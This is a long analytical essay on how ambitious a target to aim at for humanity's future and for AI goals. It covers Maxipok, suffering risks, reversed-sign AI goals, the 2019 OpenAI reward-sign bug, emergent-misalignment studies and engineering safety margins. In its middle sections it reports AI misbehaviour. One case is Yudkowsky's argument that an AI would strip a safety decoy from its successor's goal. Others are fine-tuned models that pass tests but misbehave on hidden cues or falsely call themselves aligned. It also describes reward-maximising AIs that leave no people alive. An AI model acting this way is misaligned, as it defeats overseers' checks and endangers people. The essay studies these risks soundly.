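Forethought tests this by splitting the impact of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Catastrophe counts as 0. With b for doing nothing special and x for the action, the change in expected value is

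(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The first term, the action's *existential impact*, comes from changing the chance of survival. The second, its *trajectory impact*, comes from changing how good the future is given survival.

In the earlier case of the strong world government, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. A follower of Maxipok considers only the existential impact, which is +0.01. The trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government makes things worse by 0.04 overall. It would be worth having only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1%.

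Ignoring the second term would be safe if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one worth almost nothing and one worth a great deal, and no action could move the future out of those clusters. Forethought calls this condition Dichotomy. Under it, all OK outcomes would be worth about the same, so nobody would need to aim at anything more precise.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent society will eventually reach a near-best future. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or avoid learning it. Another argument assumes that value has an upper limit and that most surviving futures would come close to it.

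The best use of resources may also be vastly better than nearly all the others. Forethought asks whether typical good uses achieve less than a thousandth of what near-best uses do. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide spread, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand. In Forethought's own informal polls, people generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, perhaps simply because they didn't want to die. Forethought is undecided about whether the best uses are that much better.

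This third argument would be an odd one for someone who wants to settle. If only the best use of resources is worth much, a pleasant future that falls short of it belongs in the worthless cluster. Dichotomy would be true, but only near-best outcomes would be OK.

Forethought's main argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide the universe's resources. If a group that uses them in the best way controls 30%, the future will be worth at least about 30% of the maximum, and a small change in the group's share will change that value. But with an enormous number of independent groups, the shares might average out to give nearly the same value in every surviving future, and survival would again matter most. Forethought also argues from uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure whether futures fall into two clusters should usually expect a more even spread, because averaging the two possibilities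 puts some probability between the clusters.

Maxipok might still be right if the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. It thinks lock-in, where values or institutions become practically permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to defend them forever because of the distances involved.

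Cotton-Barratt objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that Forethought's essay turns a rule of thumb into a much stronger claim. In the essay's version, when a decision is among the most important, any action that achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact should also achieve roughly 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. But a rule of thumb only has to give good answers more often than the other rules people might realistically use, and the world-government case shows only that this one sometimes fails. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, since rival governments can all want to avoid the end of the world even if they disagree about what should replace the present one.

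Cotton-Barratt suggests that a weaker form of Dichotomy is enough to guide many decisions. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value that would otherwise be possible. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. Preventing a lock-in that leaves 5% of the value saves 19 times as much as preventing one that leaves 95%, so ignoring the second kind may not lose much value. His wording makes clear that he is guessing about how severe most lock-ins are.

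Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth of the best feasible future. If they are right, making one permanent would be an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt's standard, however happy its inhabitants were, and people could accept it only as a stage on the way to something better. Someone who thinks it is worth half as much as the best future, as many people's intuitions suggest, could accept it permanently.

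## The case for keeping away from the worst outcomes

The worked example treats all misses of a given target as equally bad. Some people think the worst possible miss matters most, and would choose a target mainly by looking at the outcomes close to it. If a small error could lead to something far worse than ordinary failure, they would aim elsewhere, even if that meant giving up the best outcome.

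A change to the worked example illustrates their reasoning. When a miss costs 0.25, the narrow target has an expected value of 0.50 and the wide one 0.425. Now suppose that one attempt in a thousand at the narrow target ends in an outcome worth −100, and that attempts at the wide target never do. The narrow target's expected value falls to 0.40, so the wide target is better. The narrow target is better only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1,330, or below about 1 in 130 if the disaster is worth −10.

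People who make this argument about AI often worry most about suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable in severity to human extinction.

### Two kinds of near miss

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering gives two examples of how an AI could come close to human values and still do terrible harm. The first, called SignFlip, is the reversed-sign case mentioned earlier. A cosmic ray makes the AI maximise the negative of human values, and it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The more precise the description of human values, the worse the result, because the AI is better at finding what people hate.

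Tomasik compares this to an email from the 2016 US presidential election. An aide asked the IT staff of Hillary Clinton's campaign whether a security warning sent to John Podesta, the campaign's chairman, was genuine. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. The staff member later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply led to harm that gibberish would not have caused.

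In the other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik thinks the suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but there is also no reversed sign for a programmer to find.

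Good intentions sometimes go wrong in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive animals and set them free as an act of compassion. This has created a trade in which hunters catch birds to sell for release, then wait nearby to catch them again. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he worries that this may not hold for a technology that can create far more suffering than it can prevent.

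### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik supposes that the future would by default contain about a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if its goal is reversed, it creates as much suffering as it can. If the AI prevents all suffering unless its goal is reversed, expected suffering is the maximum multiplied by the chance of a reversal. Giving the AI this goal therefore increases expected suffering whenever that chance is above one in a million.

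The result is different for something rare and wanted. Most futures would contain few paperclips compared with the number that could exist. If an AI meant to make paperclips prevented them instead, the world would lose only those few. The same is true of happiness for someone who thinks nothing else matters.

The table compares these cases. It assumes that a millionth of the possible happiness and a millionth of the possible suffering would occur by default, that the two maximums are equally large, and that every attempt either succeeds completely or is completely reversed.

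| What matters | Miss cost L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering | 999,999 | 99.9999% |
| Only happiness | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| Both, equally | About 1 | About 50% |
| Both, with suffering counting ten times as much | About 10 | About 91% |

The one-in-a-million threshold therefore applies only to someone who gives happiness no weight, or almost none. Someone who thinks suffering counts ten times as much as happiness could accept up to about a 9% chance of reversal.

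The threshold also depends on how much suffering would happen anyway. Tomasik chose a millionth as an illustration, but if 1% of possible suffering would occur by default, the threshold would be 1 in 100. He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects that it does good among people who can research the problem, but is less sure that anyone should try to write it into an AI's goals.

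### Keeping the design far from disaster

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed a general principle for avoiding outcomes like SignFlip. He uses "hyperexistential risk" for an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone, and he argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to such an outcome. Two designs are close if a simple error could turn one into the other.

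An AI that maximises human values is too close to one that would bring about the worst outcomes, because the full description of human values it needs to recognise the best outcomes can also be used to identify the worst. Such an AI could also attract threats. The most effective way to coerce it would be to threaten to bring about whatever it rates lowest, which could make the worst outcomes more likely.

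One possible patch is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goal so that the event it ranks worst is something harmless, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign of the whole goal flips, the AI covers the universe with these sheets instead of torturing anyone. Someone making threats against the AI would likewise threaten to print the sheets.

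Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail because the AI would have a reason to remove it. Nobody would print the string if the AI's goal didn't treat it as a disaster. An AI that designs its own successor can therefore best keep the string from being printed by leaving W out of the successor's goal. The successor then has only V, and a sign error would again be catastrophic.

The developers could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. But they would also have to weight W carefully, or the AI would spend all its effort on preventing the event and neglect V.

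Yudkowsky prefers that early systems carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects their operators haven't approved. Such a system doesn't need information about what people consider worse than death, and if that information is left out, reversing the system's goal wouldn't direct it towards those outcomes. If the system learns from examples labelled by people, he suggests giving death and everything worse the same label.

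A limited system could still kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 is close to one that gives −34. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn the first into the second. He expects outcomes worse than death to be much easier to avoid, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people without singling out what they fear most.

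The drawback of this approach is that developers can't aim the first system at the best outcome. Even an AI that tried to do what people would want if they were wiser would need enough information to work out V, so the separation principle is a reason not to build such an AI early. Following the principle might only delay the best outcome if limited systems help people build better ones later, but it could rule that outcome out if the first system permanently determines the future.

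### Fail-safe measures

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, develops an idea of Tomasik's into a research programme. He lists four conditions for reliably reaching a utopia. The right group has to build the first superintelligence, know how to give it values, and have a good description of those values. It may also have to solve problems in decision theory and protect the system against unexpected failures. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41%.

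Gloor wants some researchers to concentrate on fail-safe measures, by which he means ways to make an AI cause less suffering if its developers fail to control it. For example, developers could give the AI a simple backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety test. Researchers could also use harmless goals in early experiments, in case a system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. He also recommends solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, since progress on other problems could otherwise turn a wide miss into a near one.

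People who disagree about ethics could support many of these measures, because hardly anyone wants vast suffering. But they would have to agree on the safety test, and the backup goal would have to take over at the right time. Developers who ignore safety might not use these measures.

Gloor argues that avoiding some outcomes is easier than hitting one specific outcome. This is plausible if the outcomes to avoid are rare and easy to recognise, but some of his examples are neither. For example, an AI with no goal related to suffering could still cause it by running worker programs that can suffer or by simulating the evolution of animals in detail. It might also fight wars with AIs from other civilisations.

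Giving an AI a modest goal could even make this worse. An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to waste resources on anything else. One that only protects a single paperclip can use almost all its resources for research and defence, which might involve minds that suffer. Gloor adds that the AI with the modest goal might be easier to bargain with.

### The reversed reward at OpenAI

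A sign error has already reversed the training of a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People compared continuations, and the researchers used their choices to build a reward that the model learned to maximise. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from natural language. The model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019).

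A change to a language model's training code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the most negative text possible while keeping its language natural. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

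The incident shows that a single bug can reverse a system's goal while leaving its abilities intact. It also supports Yudkowsky's advice about labels. The model learned what to produce from instructions about what to avoid, and might not have settled on explicit text if people had rated all negative passages equally low.

But the reward described only a preference about short pieces of fiction, which is a small part of human values. The model also couldn't hide the problem or resist being switched off, and anyone who read its output would have noticed. We can't infer from one incident how often such bugs occur or how often they would escape notice in a more capable system.

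### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

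Most of the model's answers remained acceptable. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen by the researchers and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. A model with fully reversed values would give misaligned answers almost every time.

Later tests also found partial and uneven changes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The average change was 0.565 for the most affected model, 0.306 for the next, and between 0.001 and 0.236 for the other six. The most affected model changed by 0.73 for making up facts but only 0.18 for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.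 The least affected model showed almost no change, and its architecture may limit the effect of this training method.

An experiment on honesty tests reversal more directly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and its misaligned answers rose from none to 40.7%. They then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's honesty score rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, higher than the original model's 56.3%. If fine-tuning had reversed the pattern, adding it should have made the model less honest.

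*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that bad behaviour was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and bad behaviour. It found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

Other results fit Yudkowsky's concern that a well-behaved system can be close to a badly behaved one. Nadaf studied a model before any harmful fine-tuning and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results come from one medium-sized model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model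 from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

Researchers disagree about whether such a model takes on a new persona. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers but still identified themselves as aligned AI systems. This makes a single, consistent evil persona less likely.

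It is also unclear how easily developers can prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose initial training had made them better behaved were still vulnerable. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. Larger models were more vulnerable in that study, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

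Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Sara Hooker, head of the research institute Cohere Labs, thinks AI models seem to distinguish good from bad without preferring either. If so, a model's knowledge of what is good doesn't protect people from the model misusing it. Yudkowsky and Soares see some good news in the same findings. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that training a model to behave well in one respect may improve its behaviour in others. They expect this to make relatively weak AIs more useful, but don't think it solves the problem for dangerous ones.

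### Objections

Sign errors may be too easy to catch to cause a catastrophe. The OpenAI incident led to a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, in which one participant said a system trained on a reversed goal would usually fail to learn anything. If it did learn, he thought, the developers would notice and switch it off long before it could deceive them. He saw less than a one-in-a-million chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed. He was more worried about systems that already have advanced abilities when developers give them a goal, but doubted anyone would build AI this way.

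Another participant's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe fell from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 during the discussion. Even the lower figure is over 30 times Tomasik's threshold, while the other estimate is below it. Someone who cares only about suffering could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate they believe. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar cases. Both are far below the 9% chance that someone could accept if they counted suffering ten times as much as happiness.

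Tomasik agrees that developers could reduce the risk with error-correcting memory, sanity checks and separate teams that each write their own description of the goal. These precautions would do less to prevent MisconfiguredMinds, because all the teams might share the same mistaken idea of happiness. Testing can also miss problems. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which, after some treatments for emergent misalignment, models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when certain cues appeared. Asking a model about itself isn't reliable either, because some harmful models identified themselves as aligned.

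Tomasik accepts that a wide miss could cause as much suffering as a near one. An AI that has learned some human values might avoid creating minds in the worst kinds of agony, while one that has learned none would have no reason to. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious minds than a fully successful one. Tomasik thinks SignFlip and similar cases, even if very unlikely, could still make near misses the greater danger overall, but he has no firm opinion.

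Finally, most failed attempts might leave nobody alive to suffer. An AI that pursues a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) could end up maximising its own reward signal in a world without people. Suppose that 20% of attempts succeed and that people survive 5% of the failures. People then survive in 24% of cases, and five sixths of those are successes. But if only 1% of attempts succeed and people survive 20% of the failures, about 95% of the cases with survivors are failures. The disagreement is about how hard it is to get everything right, and how often an AI would keep people alive but miss something else that makes life worth living. Even if everyone died, the AI could create other minds that suffer, which is what most concerns Tomasik and Gloor.

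## The case for calculating the safety margin

Someone who wants to avoid a disaster still has to decide how wide a safety margin to leave. Engineers and decision analysts treat this as a calculation. A wider margin makes disaster less likely, but it means aiming for a lesser result. They would widen the margin until widening it a little more would lose as much in the result as it would gain in safety.

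### One more minute at the station

Cotton-Barratt gives figures for the traveller deciding how early to reach the station. With a margin of one minute, they miss the train half the time. The chance of missing it falls to 5% with a margin of five minutes, 3% with six, 2% with seven, 1.5% with eight and 0.1% with fifteen. Missing the train is as bad as waiting 100 minutes.

Each extra minute of margin adds a minute of waiting. The sixth minute cuts the chance of missing the train by two percentage points, which saves two minutes on average. The seventh cuts it by one point and saves one minute, which just offsets the extra wait. The eighth saves only half a minute. The best margin is therefore six or seven minutes, and a traveller who keeps to it will still miss 2% or 3% of trains.

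If missing the train were ten times as bad, perhaps because of a job interview, an extra minute would be worthwhile whenever it cut the chance of missing by more than 0.1 percentage points. On the same figures, any margin from 12 to 15 minutes would then be equally good, which is only about double the earlier margin.

Cotton-Barratt draws from such cases the general principle that people should choose so that they could err in either direction. Someone who has never missed a flight, for instance, may be spending too much time in airports. The principle allows one mistake to be much more likely than the other, as when a sensible traveller often arrives too early for a job interview and almost never too late. It also needs a range of options. If a shop sells only three bike locks, at £5, £20 and £50, the buyer may have to compare them directly.

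### The aim-point model

A developer can use the traveller's rule too. Suppose that a result x is worth x, so that higher results are better, up to an edge at 1. Any result beyond the edge is a disaster worth −L. A drug that helps more as the dose rises, until it becomes poisonous, works roughly like this. The developer chooses an aim point a and gets

x = a + s·z,

where s is the spread and z is a random error with a typical size of 1. The safety margin is 1 − a. Measured in spreads, it is u = (1 − a)/s.

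Let F(u) be the probability that z is below u, which is the chance of staying short of the edge. Let f(u) be the density of z at u, or how much probability there is per unit of distance at that point. Now suppose the developer raises the aim by a tiny amount d. Results that stay short of the edge improve by d, so the expected gain is d·F(u). But some results that would have landed just short of the edge now cross it. The probability of this is d·f(u)/s, and each of those results falls in value from 1 to −L, a loss of 1 + L. The gain and the loss are equal when

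f(u)/F(u) = s/(1 + L).

This equation gives the best margin. The table shows the results when L is 9 and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Spread | Best aim | Chance of crossing the edge | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.09% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.33% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.7% | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.39 | 0.16 | 1.5% | About 0 |

With a spread of 0.03, the developer should aim for a near-best outcome. With a spread of 0.2, it should aim for one worth about half as much. Above a spread of about 0.39, making no attempt is at least as good as any aim. So people who disagree about whether to be ambitious, settle or hold back may agree about how bad a disaster would be and disagree only about how accurate the developer is.

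Aiming too high loses more expected value than aiming too low. With a spread of 0.1, for example, the best aim is 0.73. Aiming 0.1 above that loses 0.30, while aiming 0.1 below it loses only 0.07. A developer who is unsure of the best aim should therefore err on the low side, especially since people often misjudge their own spread.

Experience may not reveal the mistake. At the best aim, this developer crosses the edge about once in 300 attempts, so ten safe results in a row are weak evidence that the margin is right. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about people who have taken only a few flights.

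The model also assumes that the developer knows exactly where the edge is. If the edge's position is uncertain, with a spread of 0.1 around 1, the best aim falls from 0.73 to about 0.64, because this adds to the uncertainty already in the model.

### What accuracy is worth

A more accurate developer can use a smaller margin. If the margin stays at u spreads, cutting the spread raises the aim by u times the cut, and so raises the expected value by about the same amount. When L is 9 and the spread is 0.1, u is 2.7, so reducing the spread from 0.10 to 0.09 adds about 0.027 to the expected value.

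At the same spread, u is 1.7 when L is 0 and 3.5 when L is 99. Accuracy is worth more when misses do more harm, but the difference is much smaller than in the worked example with two fixed targets. In that example, raising the success rate by ten percentage points was worth ten times as much when L was 9 as when L was 0. A developer who can move the aim point can make costly misses rare without becoming more accurate.

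Accuracy also costs something. Suppose a spread of s costs 0.01/s, so that halving the spread doubles the cost. When L is 9, the developer should stop improving at a spread of about 0.059, where accuracy costs 0.17 and the margin is also 0.17. When L is 99, the best spread is about 0.052, which costs 0.19. If the developer can also aim lower, even a much worse disaster justifies only a little more spending on accuracy.

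The developer's method can matter as much as the amount spent. *Optimal strategies for throwing accurately* (Venkadesan and Mahadevan, 2010) modelled an arm throwing a ball into a bin. For a bin above the shoulder, the best underarm throw was more accurate than the best overarm one. But the underarm throw's accuracy dropped sharply if the thrower chose a slightly wrong release angle. A thrower who couldn't plan the angle precisely might do better with the overarm throw.

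Only part of an improvement in accuracy goes toward safety, because the best aim also rises. When the spread in the table falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the best aim rises from 0.32 to 0.73, and the chance of disaster falls only from 1.1% to 0.33%. Similarly, Hansson (2006) cites evidence in *Safe Design* that people whose cars have better brakes drive faster or brake later. This may be a reasonable use of better brakes, but an engineer who expects people to keep driving as before will overestimate how many accidents the brakes prevent.

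### When extreme errors are common

The normal distribution has thin tails, so errors many times larger than usual almost never happen. In heavy-tailed distributions, such errors are uncommon but still a serious possibility. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve near the middle. The next table compares it with the normal distribution when the scale of the errors, s in the formula, is 0.1.

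| Miss cost L | Best aim, normal errors | Expected value | Best aim, heavy-tailed errors | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 99 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.004 |

If errors are normally distributed, the best aim is nearly the same whether a disaster is nine or 99 times as bad as the best outcome is good, but the worse disaster removes nearly all the value of trying when errors are heavy-tailed.

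Extra margin reduces the chance of disaster much faster when errors are normal than when they are heavy-tailed. Widening the margin from two spreads to four cuts that chance from 2.3% to 0.003% with normal errors, but only from 7.0% to 1.4% with heavy-tailed ones. If the penalty becomes ten times as large, the developer has to widen the margin until the density of errors at its edge is about a tenth of what it was. With normal errors, this takes less than one extra spread, because the density falls faster and faster. With heavy-tailed errors, the margin has to grow from 3.9 to 7.4 spreads, because the density far from the centre is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance.

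The two columns differ partly because the heavy-tailed errors are larger overall, with extremes raising their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.17. If normal errors had that standard deviation, the best aims would be 0.57 when L is 9 and 0.43 when L is 99. The best aim is therefore lower for heavy-tailed errors than for normal errors of the same standard deviation only when misses are extremely costly.

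Wrongly assuming that errors are normal can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. When L is 99, a developer who believes that errors are normal will aim at 0.65 and expect to cross the edge once in about 3,700 attempts. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the developer will cross it once in about 50 attempts, and the expected value is −1.38 instead of 0.63. The opposite mistake does much less harm. Someone who aims at 0.26 when errors are normal still has an expected value of 0.26. If these are the only two aims available, the lower one is better when the chance of a heavy tail exceeds about 21%.

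Those who fear the worst outcomes and those who want to calculate a margin can therefore reach different conclusions from the same formula. Someone who believes the tails are thin will conclude that a modest margin makes even terrible disasters manageable, while someone who believes they are heavy may see the same disaster as a good reason not to try.

### How engineers balance strength and cost

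Structural engineers make this kind of calculation when they decide how strong a building should be. Rackwitz (2003), in *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities*, defines the best structure as the one that maximises

Z = B − C − D,

where B is the benefit of having it, C is the cost of building it and D is the expected cost of failure, with future amounts discounted. More strength raises C and lowers D. The best strength is where a little more would add as much to C as it takes off D.

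In his example, a structure faces about one severe disturbance a year, such as a storm or an earthquake. The structure costs $1 million plus an amount that rises with its strength. A collapse would cost $3 million plus the price of rebuilding, and would kill about ten people.

An owner who leaves the deaths out of the calculation should make the structure 3.76 times as strong, on average, as the average disturbance, which gives it a 7.1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year. An owner who adds $5.8 million for the deaths should raise the strength to 4.03 times the average disturbance, which lowers the yearly chance of failure to 3.2 in 100,000. The extra strength costs less than $5,000 under Rackwitz's cost formula.

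In the second calculation, the total loss from a collapse is about 2.4 times as large and the best failure rate is a little less than half as high, but the best strength is only 7% higher. This is the thin-tailed pattern again, and it depends on Rackwitz's assumption that very strong disturbances and very weak structures quickly become rare.

His figure of $5.8 million also counts only the earnings lost through deaths, at $580,000 per person. He estimates that society would be willing to pay about $3.3 million to prevent one death. If the owner used that figure instead, the best strength would be about 4.5. Deaths would then account for most of the cost of a collapse, but the structure would need to be only about a fifth stronger than if the owner ignored them.

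The answer also depends on who does the calculation. In the example, the owner discounts future losses at 5% a year and the public at 1.85%. Counting the deaths at $5.8 million, the public would want a strength of 4.35 and a failure rate of 1.2 in 100,000, about a sixth of the rate that suits an owner who ignores the deaths. Lower discount rates favour stronger structures because a collapse decades away counts for more. As the discount rate approaches zero, Rackwitz's best design approaches perfect safety, which no real structure can achieve.

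Many people object to setting a price on safety when lives are at stake. Rackwitz replies that society can also save lives through medical care and safer roads, so money spent on a building has to save lives efficiently. This argument is good when the money could go to those other uses, but weaker when an owner would keep the savings while other people bear the risk.

### Target reliability

Few designers work through such a calculation for every building. Codes of practice give them a target reliability, which sets the highest chance of failure the design may have. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a widely used Probabilistic Model Code, derived its targets by comparing costs and benefits for simple example structures. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends these yearly failure probabilities:

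| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Small | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Failure usually has minor consequences for silos and masts, moderate ones for apartment and office buildings, and large ones for hospitals and major bridges. The most common case is a structure with moderate consequences and a normal cost of safety. *Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) gives the table currently used in both the JCSS code and ISO 2394, the international standard on the reliability of structures.

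The cost of safety affects these targets more than the consequences of failure do. Moving down any column, from the highest cost to the lowest, makes the target 100 times stricter, while moving across a row from minor to large consequences makes it only 10 or 20 times stricter. Engineers therefore accept more risk when safety is expensive, even if a failure would be equally bad.

Designers also accept more risk when they are very uncertain. The JCSS advises a less strict target if the load or the strength varies by more than about 40% of its average, as earthquake loads often do, because high reliability would cost too much. If both vary by less than 10%, it advises a stricter target, because designers can reach one with little effort. The aim-point model gives the same result. When the spread rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the best aim falls far, but the chance of disaster at that aim still more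 than triples.

The JCSS makes targets stricter for parts that would break suddenly, since people would have no time to react, and looser for existing buildings, which are expensive to strengthen. The table doesn't cover collapses caused by human error or the worst disasters. If a failure would cost more than about nine times as much as construction, and the loss is large in absolute terms, the JCSS instead recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure shouldn't be built.

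Engineers often express these targets as a reliability index, which, like u, measures the margin as a number of spreads. The index runs from 3.1 for the loosest target in the table to 4.7 for the strictest. If the errors have thin tails, increasing the margin by about half therefore makes failure about 1,000 times less likely.

This makes it hard to check the targets by working backwards from existing designs. An aim of 0.61 is right for a developer with heavy-tailed errors and a miss cost of 9, but if the errors are normal, the same aim is right only if the miss cost is about 530. Real codes have this problem too. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* argues that two code formats can be about equally easy to justify, yet imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

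The targets may be less scientific than they look. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* says that code writers typically use judgement to set somewhat arbitrary low failure probabilities for high-consequence events, and that nobody knows exactly what failure rate society would accept for buildings. The JCSS treats its probabilities as degrees of belief, which are at best good estimates of how often failures happen. The table is therefore better evidence of how engineers think risk should vary between structures than of how often a particular structure will fall down.

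### Safety factors

Engineers were adding safety margins long before they could calculate such probabilities. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the greatest load it should face in use, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can bear twice that load. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 book by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. A few years later, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

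Modern codes often split the safety factor in two. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes a method in which designers start with a high estimate of the load, such as a value the load will stay below 95% of the time, and a low estimate of the strength, such as a value that 95% of the material will exceed. They multiply the load estimate by one factor and divide the strength estimate by the other, and the design passes if the adjusted strength is at least as large as the adjusted load. For example, if the load estimate is 100 and the factors are 1.5 for load and 1.2 for strength, the strength estimate must be at least 180.

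Code writers can derive these factors from a cost calculation. Köhler explains that they first work out the best failure probability for a whole class of structures, then choose factors that bring designs as close to it as possible. A designer can then follow the rule without estimating any probabilities. But because one set of factors has to serve many different structures, some will be stronger than they need to be and others weaker.

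Toxicologists use similar rules to set safe doses. They often begin with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. If the starting dose in mice was 50 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for people would be 0.5. They can divide again if the animal study was short or left out some kinds of harm.

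Clausen and Cantwell see such rules as practical ways to make decisions, not as definitions of the right decision. Their example is the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Two seconds would be too short for people with slow reactions, and four would add delay when three is safe enough. The rule therefore contains some information about probabilities and values, although drivers don't have to calculate anything. It also involves some satisficing, since drivers who follow it seek enough safety, not the most possible.

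### When the calculation could be wrong

Hansson argues that engineers need safety factors as well as calculated failure probabilities. In standard accounts, a safety factor protects against five things: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, mistakes in the theory of how a structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they have much less information for estimating the other three.

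Even loads and materials can be hard to model. Test results for a material may fit two distributions equally well, because most results fall in the middle, where the distributions are similar. But the chance of failure depends on the tails, where they can differ enormously. Engineers would need a great many tests to tell a thin tail from a heavy one, and the earlier example shows how much the difference can matter.

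Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who designs a ship that supposedly can't sink. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. People also believed the *Titanic* was unsinkable, because four of its 16 watertight compartments could flood without danger. It carried lifeboats for only about half of the people on board.

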